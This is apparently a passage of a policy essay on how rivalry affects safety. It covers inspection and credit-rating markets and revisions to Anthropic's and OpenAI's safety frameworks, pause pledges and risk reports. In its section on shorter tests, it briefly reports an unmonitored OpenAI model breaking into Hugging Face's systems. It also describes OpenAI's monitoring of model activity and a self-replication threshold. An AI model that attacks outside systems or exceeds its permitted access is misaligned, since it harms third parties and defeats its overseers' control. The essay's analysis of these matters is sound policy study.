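The experiment cannot show that competition caused the unsafe play, because it had no comparison group of people developing the technology without a rival. The researchers also did not control the rivals' moves, so they cannot be sure that one unsafe move caused the next. The players risked only their own earnings, while much of the danger from AI falls on people outside the companies. Companies also have boards and lawyers, and far more than £2 at stake. The game does make it plausible that people may respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even if they have no particular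 taste for gambling.

### The same question in 45 experiments

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, compared moral behaviour with and without competition, a comparison the race game lacks. They invited research teams to design online experiments, each with a competitive and a non-competitive version, then ran 45 of the designs, randomly assigning 18,123 people to them. In one design, people solved puzzles for 10p each and reported their own scores, so they could cheat. The competitive version paid another 70p to anyone who reported a higher score than a randomly chosen participant. In another design, people did a dull task and then decided how much of 50p to give to charity. The competitive version offered a £10 prize to the person who did best at the task out of 25.

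Across all 45 designs, competition made conduct worse by 0.086 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144. This is a very small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve and we pick at random one person who had to compete and one who did not, the second will behave better about 52 times in 100.

Results differed between designs far more than chance would explain. The true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve conduct in about three designs out of ten. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single experiment with a randomly chosen design could easily find anything from a harm of 0.477 standard deviations to a benefit of 0.308. The AI race game is a single design, so even a perfect version of it would be weak evidence about competition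 in general.

It is not clear why the designs differed so much. In 26 of them, people's behaviour affected their chance of winning, as it does in a race where cutting corners saves time. Huber and colleagues found no clear evidence that competition did more harm in these designs than in the rest, although 45 designs may be too few to reveal a difference. They also looked at the kind of behaviour each team measured and whether winners received money, but all these features together explained only about 6% of the variation.

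Short experiments also leave out selection, which only data from real industries can capture. A business that refuses to cheat may lose customers until it closes, so conduct in an industry can get worse even if nobody in it becomes less honest.

### Garages that test exhausts

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private businesses, mostly garages, to carry it out. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, but a station can still attract drivers by passing their cars, and many stations also sell repairs worth far more than the test. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

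Each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a station raised a car's chance of passing there by 0.089 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so one more rival turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had about three times that effect. The researchers estimate that at least 39,000 more tests over the four years would have ended in failure if no station had had a rival that close.

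Areas with many stations differ from other areas in many ways, so the researchers looked at cases where competition should make no difference. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university, so they have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch stations, did not rise either.

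They also compared cars that are easier and harder to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 can pass with two of these checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.254 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. This suggests cheating, although older cars also fail more often, which leaves more room for any effect to appear.

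Bennett and colleagues accept that they cannot prove competition caused the leniency, because stations choose where to open. They also inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, provides separate evidence that stations manipulate tests. It found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

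Chile offers a better test, because the government there decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area, and it increased the number in 13 areas. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of older cars to compare the same cars and the same companies before and after a new rival arrived. The rival raised the share of cars that passed at existing companies by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so the failure rate fell by about half. Air pollution in these areas rose by about 20%.

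The effect was largest where a single company had served the whole area, and rivals after the first added little. This may explain why the effect in New York was so small. A station there with no rival within 0.2 miles might still have had several within a short drive, so the researchers could not observe what happens when a true monopoly ends. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several companies compete, they found almost no effect, even though other evidence shows that inspectors there cheat.

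The Chilean study has weaknesses too. The government added companies mainly where the number of cars was growing, and more cars could themselves mean more pollution. Pass rates also began to rise at least six months before the new rival opened, which would normally suggest some other cause. The economists answer that companies knew about a new rival a year ahead and started building a reputation for easy passes.

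In their model of two competing companies, either both inspect honestly or both cheat. Both would earn more if both were honest, because they split the same drivers either way and cheating puts their licences at risk. This is the kind of coordination failure found in the race models, and in Chile the companies ended up with the worse outcome for both. The economists estimate that competition between inspectors has raised vehicle emissions in Santiago by 31%. They conclude that the government should let companies bid for the right to be an area's only inspector.

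*Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (2022) covers 22.5 million inspections in Sweden and supports a similar conclusion. Competition made inspectors more lenient even though Sweden had designed the market to reduce the temptation to break the rules.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to default on its debts. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating and prefers a high one because that makes borrowing cheaper. Investors, who want accuracy, use the ratings for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, long dominated the business, and many policymakers believed more competition would improve it.

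In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn tested this belief using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but its growth varied by industry. Between the first and second halves of the period they studied, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare how the two older agencies behaved in industries where Fitch grew quickly with how they behaved where it grew slowly.

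Where Fitch gained more market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to the interest investors demanded. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, low-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as high-rated ones to default within three years when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

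One possible explanation is that an agency gives up some business today when it rates accurately, in return for a reputation that will bring profits later. A strong new rival makes those later profits smaller, so the agency has less reason to be accurate. Reputation is also a weak check on rating agencies because defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, so investors can take a long time to notice that an agency has become careless.

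Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were going to rise anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. They also found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so defaults had not become harder to foresee in general. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used the same measure of competition, controlled for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. The evidence on credit ratings is therefore less settled than the evidence on car inspections, where data from three countries agree.

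### When competition makes products safer

The garages in New York gave their customers the passing results they wanted. The same pressure to please customers can also make products safer. If buyers can tell which products might hurt them, a company that cuts corners gets a bad reputation and loses sales, and it loses more sales when customers can switch to a competitor than when it has a monopoly.

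Good evidence shows that competition improves quality that customers can see. Olivares and Cachon, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that car dealers with more local rivals kept more cars in stock, and that the effect continued up to the eighth rival. But safety is much harder for customers to see. Airline passengers know at once if their flight is late, but they rarely find out when an airline has neglected its maintenance.

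Chile's inspections come closer to a test of safety, because they cover brakes and other mechanical parts as well as exhausts. When a new rival arrived, the pass rate for the safety checks rose by about 5 percentage points, just as it did for emissions. Pollution increased, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers may learn about a fault even when the inspector passes the car, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Drivers have more reason to do this for bad brakes, which endanger them, than for a dirty exhaust, which mostly harms other people. The result is only suggestive, since accidents have many causes and a small effect could be hard to detect, and it does not show that competition improved safety.

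Less rivalry does not guarantee better conduct either. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues studied carmakers that colluded to evade pollution rules, and estimated the loss to society at between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion. The carmakers still profited from breaking the rules after they had stopped competing on compliance, whereas a monopoly inspector in Chile gains little by passing a car that pollutes too much, because the driver cannot go elsewhere.

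| What companies provide | Who pays, and for what | Who bears the harm | What more competition did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Drivers, who want a pass | Everyone who breathes the air | More passes, and more pollution in Chile |
| Brake and other safety checks | Drivers, who want a pass but also a safe car | Drivers and other road users | More passes, but no measured rise in accidents |
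| Corporate credit ratings | Bond issuers, who want a high rating | Investors | Higher and less accurate ratings (Becker and Milbourn), or no effect on ratings (Bae and colleagues) |
| Cars in stock at a dealer | Buyers, who want a choice | Buyers | Larger stocks |

Competition helps when the people who pay can judge quality and would also suffer if it were poor. Being able to judge quality is not enough. Drivers in New York could see which inspection stations were likely to pass them, and this made competition harmful. Where the interests of those who pay differ from those of the people at risk, changing who pays may do more good than changing the number of rivals. Economists tested this idea with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

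AI products can have both kinds of problem. Customers notice some faults, as they would bad brakes, but a rare catastrophe would mostly harm other people, as exhaust fumes do.

But garages and rating agencies compete for customers year after year, and none of them can win the whole market by being first. Their records show how the fear of losing customers affects people who check others' work, but not how much a race adds to that fear or how the companies that build the technology respond to it.

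## What happens to AI companies' safety promises when rivals move faster

Governments partly write the rules under which garages and rating agencies compete, but AI developers have mostly written their own. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar documents. These policies, called safety frameworks, set out which dangers a company tests its models for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. The companies date their revisions, so anyone can follow how the promises changed as competition grew.

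A company that promises restraint on its own is like the careful player in the prisoner's dilemma, who earns nothing if the rival rushes. So it has a reason to weaken the promise or make it depend on what rivals do. Companies have done both, although competition does not explain every change.

Many experts expect competition to do serious harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. Competition between developers or states tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average severity. The experts put the chance that competition leads to catastrophe within five years at 16.6% if nobody takes new precautions. These are judgements, though, and companies' safety frameworks are better evidence of what companies do.

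### What a safety framework contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could open a new route to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

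For cyberattacks, a model rates High if, for example, it can carry out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It rates Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that when OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had decided.

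Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI also writes the thresholds, chooses the tests and can revise the whole framework. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks, but the companies still write most of the contents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to show how its practices fit the new laws, and described the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

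### Permission to follow a careless rival

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). As conditions, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

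Suppose three companies all adopt this clause, and their safeguards score 8, 7 and 3 on a common scale. After the weakest company releases a dangerous model, the other two may relax their safeguards to just above 3. The weakest company cannot use the clause, because no other company has weaker safeguards. The clause can therefore spread one company's low standards to the rest, though it cannot start the decline.

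The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because a second poorly protected model adds little danger if criminals can already get help from a rival's model. This is also the best argument for the clause, since strict safeguards at one company protect few people if a similar model is available elsewhere without them. But the same reasoning lets every company treat its own contribution as small, even when the companies together have made a dangerous capability easy to obtain.

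Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Competition clearly explains why these clauses exist, since they are about competitors. But they only permit a company to adjust its safety promises, and it may never do so. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment would at least make it easier for outsiders to notice one.

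### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic originally promised more than it does now. Its 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. As worded, the promise did not depend on what other developers did.

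Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy ended that when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do, and separately lists more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of the second list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The same wording appears in version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.

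Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise because it expected that it might one day pause and lose ground.

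Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons for the revision. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show for certain whether a model had crossed a threshold. Politicians in Washington had turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that stronger models would need. A report by the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of protection against model theft as "currently not possible".

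Press coverage emphasized competition from rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

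The ambiguity of tests probably explains some of the revision. Anthropic replaced detailed lists of future safeguards with a general requirement for strong arguments that a model is safe, which is reasonable if nobody can say in advance which safeguards will work. But neither this ambiguity nor the difficulty of the safeguards explains why Anthropic gave up the pause, which was meant for exactly the case in which safeguards were not ready. A company without rivals could wait until they were ready, with some delay to its income. A company loses much more by waiting when rivals keep going, so competition is a better explanation. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in dropping the pause, and an outsider cannot separate that interest from its concern about careless rivals.

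People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the revision by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions mentioned doing so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The insider accepts that Anthropic gave the impression that the policy was binding. One critic, replying on the forum LessWrong, recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that it was. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

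The dispute matters for the race as well as for Anthropic's reputation. The benefit that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in commitments to caution depends on those commitments being binding. If a firm can withdraw its promise when rivals speed up, those rivals have much less reason to slow down.

Anthropic kept some promises that depend on what its competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

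| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
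| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. This omission is serious because Armstrong and colleagues found that a disaster is most likely when the leading teams are close. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same danger anyway.

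The promise to match careful competitors is an attempt to solve a trust dilemma, but it requires strong evidence that all of them are careful. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors and thinks each is 90% likely to be careful, independently of the others. The chance that all four are careful is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just below the two-thirds confidence needed to make care worthwhile in the earlier trust dilemma. A condition that seems easy to meet with one rival can therefore fail with several, even if each is probably trustworthy.

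### Thresholds that change as models approach them

A company can also keep a promise but change the point at which it applies. Anthropic's change log gives several examples.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards | At the level first chosen, this ability did not justify them |
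| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for the next safety level before it builds models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | The security standard known as ASL-3 no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger was users getting round its safeguards |
| July 2026 | Progress that is steady or slowing does not cross the AI research threshold, even if it would be far slower without AI tools | The threshold is meant to detect AI progress that feeds on itself |

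Anthropic gives technical reasons for the changes and doesn't mention competition. Each reason could be right, but motivated reasoning would produce the same kind of record. The timing of the May 2025 change invites suspicion, because Anthropic began applying ASL-3 to its models that month, and a narrower standard is easier to meet. But Anthropic also tightened its policy elsewhere, adding a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and another for weapons development in March 2025. Competition may therefore explain some of these changes, but the evidence for this is weak.

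In November 2026 Anthropic crossed its AI research threshold. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would. If computing power and efficiency together normally grow 9-fold in a year, they would grow 81-fold at double the pace. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the company's prospectus, the document it filed to sell shares to the public. On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on its current ones.

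Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep records of all critical AI development and search them for security threats, carry out ambitious security research and test its models' behaviour systematically. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information, the policy also requires an outside review of the report. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but later that month it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

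OpenAI reached a threshold of its own in the summer. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, was Critical for cyberattacks. On 18 August, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for the model's release, and the company then released the model.

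The evidence that competition led OpenAI to rewrite its rules is weak, although doing so just as a model reached the threshold looks like moving the goalposts. Another unreleased OpenAI model had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI tightened its practices before finishing the new text. The threshold had a real effect, since OpenAI slowed some training and isolated risky work from the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these measures as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research".

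The 2025 text did not work quite as written, however. It required OpenAI to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had to specify them for a model that already existed, with rivals close behind and its own leaders deciding what was adequate. Commercial pressure is most likely to distort judgement under these conditions, even if it did not do so here. The April 2025 version still appears to be in force. When OpenAI replaces it, what happens to the requirement to halt will be better evidence of whether the company's commitments are getting stronger or weaker than the rewrite itself.

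### Shorter tests and thinner reports

Companies can also spend less time on tests without changing their promise to run them. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In the framework it published that month, OpenAI described a growing set of automated tests designed for more frequent releases, alongside slower investigations by experts.

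Competition may explain the faster releases, but so may a change in technology. OpenAI wrote that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A small update needs less new testing than a new model. Automated tests can cover a lot quickly, but they are less suited to finding dangers that nobody thought to test for. A shorter review is therefore a warning sign, but it does not by itself show that a company tested less thoroughly.

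In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced staff to repeat tests when they could have been improving them. In this case, a less demanding schedule may have led to better testing.

The number of people doing safety work matters too, but outsiders know little about it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

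Some failures have simpler causes than haste. OpenAI left the model that broke into Hugging Face unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This resembles the unintended defection that Askell and colleagues described. A race could make such mistakes more common by leaving less time to look for them, but Pachocki's account does not show that it caused this one.

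Competition's influence is easier to see in what companies publish. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration in AI progress at "less than a factor of 2", the threshold being 2. METR read the full version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. The public statement was true, but it hid how close the company was to the threshold, and METR thought it understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

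Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This may be a good reason, since publishing the information could make the race more dangerous if rivals would use it to go faster. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets and make it harder for outsiders to check its decisions. In November, the company announced in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The prospectus did not identify the future models the decision was based on.

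Other changes to Anthropic's reporting are mixed. In July 2026 the company began requiring itself to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, whereas it had previously shared them with all staff who had regular clearance. The same revision requires it to disclose whenever it removes something from the public version.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios for *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents and was "not alone in this". OpenAI was working on such a policy. A company that reports an accident when its rivals stay silent looks more dangerous than they do, so competition discourages disclosure unless everyone has to disclose.

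### When companies accept a cost

Companies have also voluntarily made sacrifices for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. In a June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

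On 9 June, after a delay of about two months, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If Epoch AI's trend is a fair guide to how soon rivals would catch up, Anthropic could wait that long without losing its lead in this ability. The episode shows that a leading company will give up some sales for safety, as the race models allow. It is weaker evidence of what the same company would do if a rival were a few weeks behind.

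Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was in a less comfortable position when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had on that test. The model still led open-weight models in early December on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

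Moonshot removed some hacking knowledge from its model, which weakens the claim that Chinese rivals leave no room for caution. But Moonshot gave up little, because most customers do not buy a model to attack computers. The model is also still far better at hacking than the one before it, and anyone can download it and try to train the missing knowledge back in.

OpenAI's new monitoring uses automated detectors to check a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This is close to the trade-off that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modelled. But OpenAI accepted it only after one of its models had attacked another company, so the accident may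 have changed its view of the danger more than any promise did.

Anthropic has also met some of its voluntary goals early. It aimed to build an internal system by January 2027 that was at least as good at finding ways round its safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026. The company judged its own success. The system also helps protect its products, so safety and profit did not conflict much in this case.

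### A race to the top or another racer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a careful company can turn competition to good use. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", the company builds powerful models, shows that safe practices are workable and pressures others to copy them. For example, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few people have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

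Amodei writes that the strategy works best for the leading company, which can pull others along more strongly, but still works to some extent for a company further back. He acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He maintains that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. He is an interested party, since the strategy is also the argument for Anthropic's existence.

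There is some evidence that AI companies influence their rivals' safety practices. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria. Anthropic also points out that some companies now use filters similar to its own against biological weapons, and that the ideas behind the voluntary frameworks helped to shape laws in California, New York and Europe. Similar practices do not prove influence, because all of the companies faced the same dangers and many of the same critics, but OpenAI's reference to Anthropic makes some influence likely.

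Weaker promises may spread in the same way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published their clauses about other developers by April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause ten months later. But Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to revise it if rivals made no similar commitments, so Anthropic may not have taken the idea from them.

The objection to Amodei's argument is that a careful company at the frontier still adds another competitor to the race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning about the danger but believed the company was trying its best.

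The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues partly supports this objection, but it also partly supports a possible defence of Anthropic, that leaving would achieve little if the others raced just as fast without it. Which argument is stronger depends on how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, and no one can observe how fast they would have moved without it.

Companies copied frameworks, reports and filters, which did little to weaken their competitive position. Anthropic judged that it could run its ASL-3 safeguards alone at reasonable cost. Keeping its promise to pause could have set it back far more, and Anthropic withdrew that promise, citing the lack of similar restraint elsewhere. A race to the top therefore seems able to spread safety measures that are popular or easy to adopt, but there is little sign that it can sustain a burdensome one when rivals refuse to follow.

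Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together. In February 2026 it acknowledged that this had mostly not happened. In November Amodei proposed laws to require risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development. The laws would bind competitors even if they chose not to follow Anthropic's example.

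## Money, belief and control inside AI companies

Even if a law bound every developer, people inside each company would still have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of them own shares in the company, and many joined because they believe in its work. OpenAI and Anthropic have set up committees and a trust meant to resist commercial pressure. Those bodies work only if their members see a reason to step in, and research on self-serving judgement suggests that people with a stake in the answer can, in good faith, fail to see one.

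### How interest bends an honest estimate

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments based on a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist hit by a car sued the driver for $100,000. Two players read the same case file, one as the motorcyclist and one as the driver. Each privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and then they tried to settle before legal costs used up their money.

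When players knew their role before reading the file, their guesses were about $18,600 apart and 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with about $6,900 and 6% when they learned their role only after reading. Much of the bias therefore arose as players read the evidence. Warning players about this bias did not help, but in a later experiment, asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut failures to settle from 35% to 4%.

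Like the players who know their role in advance, employees of an AI company know which side they are on before they see a model's test results.

Conflicts of interest can bias professionals too. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors five difficult cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company under audit had hired them, and half that they were working for an outsider who might invest in it. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. The gap was modest, and the auditors' own valuations differed too little to rule out chance. But the experiment may have understated the bias, because no real client existed and the auditors had reasons to be on their guard. The consent form mentioned bias, and all of them had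 recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

In a second experiment, 56 people advised either the buyer or the seller of an invented company. They then estimated its value, knowing that only the experimenter would see their answer, and earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, so they seem to have believed what they had been arguing.

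Some advisers earned a flat $9, some earned more if their client did well, and some hoped the client would reward them with further work. The type of pay had no significant effect on their private estimates. The experiment could easily have missed an effect, because there were fewer than 20 advisers on each type of pay and only a few dollars were at stake, but it does show that bias can arise without a financial incentive. The advisers also underestimated their bias. Those working for buyers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but the estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

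*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for how professionals become compromised without noticing.

Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, and it may not work. In an experiment published by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in 2005, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or $24 if they had to disclose this interest. The guessers discounted the advice after the disclosure, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. Perhaps the advisers felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had the same worry about the American accounting reforms of 2002,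 according to a summary by Management And Accounting Web. An AI company that publishes its executives' shareholdings gives outsiders useful information, but it does not make the executives' judgement more neutral.

### Shares and the belief in "better us than them"

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, selling 1.127 billion at $83 each, or about $94 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), worth about $20 billion at that price. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 5%, each founder would lose about $1 billion on paper. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce each founder's personal loss to about $200 million. The pledge weakens the selfish motive to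 avoid delays, but a founder who wants to fund good causes also has a reason to prefer a higher share price.

Ordinary employees have large sums at stake too. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. An employee who expects to sell shares soon has a financial reason to hope that safety tests go well.

Outsiders can only infer that such holdings affect safety decisions, because they can't see how the same people would have decided without the holdings. The inference is reasonable, given how little it took to bias the advisers in the experiment. Those advisers were biased even though their fees were flat, which suggests that paying safety staff in cash would not be enough to make them impartial, because they would still be working for one side.

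The belief that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that their own company will handle it better than its rivals, helps tie them to that side. Rival companies can each believe that they are the most careful, though at most one can be right. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The two helped to found OpenAI later that year. Several senior employees who were worried about OpenAI's approach to safety left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a safer alternative to both OpenAI and Google.

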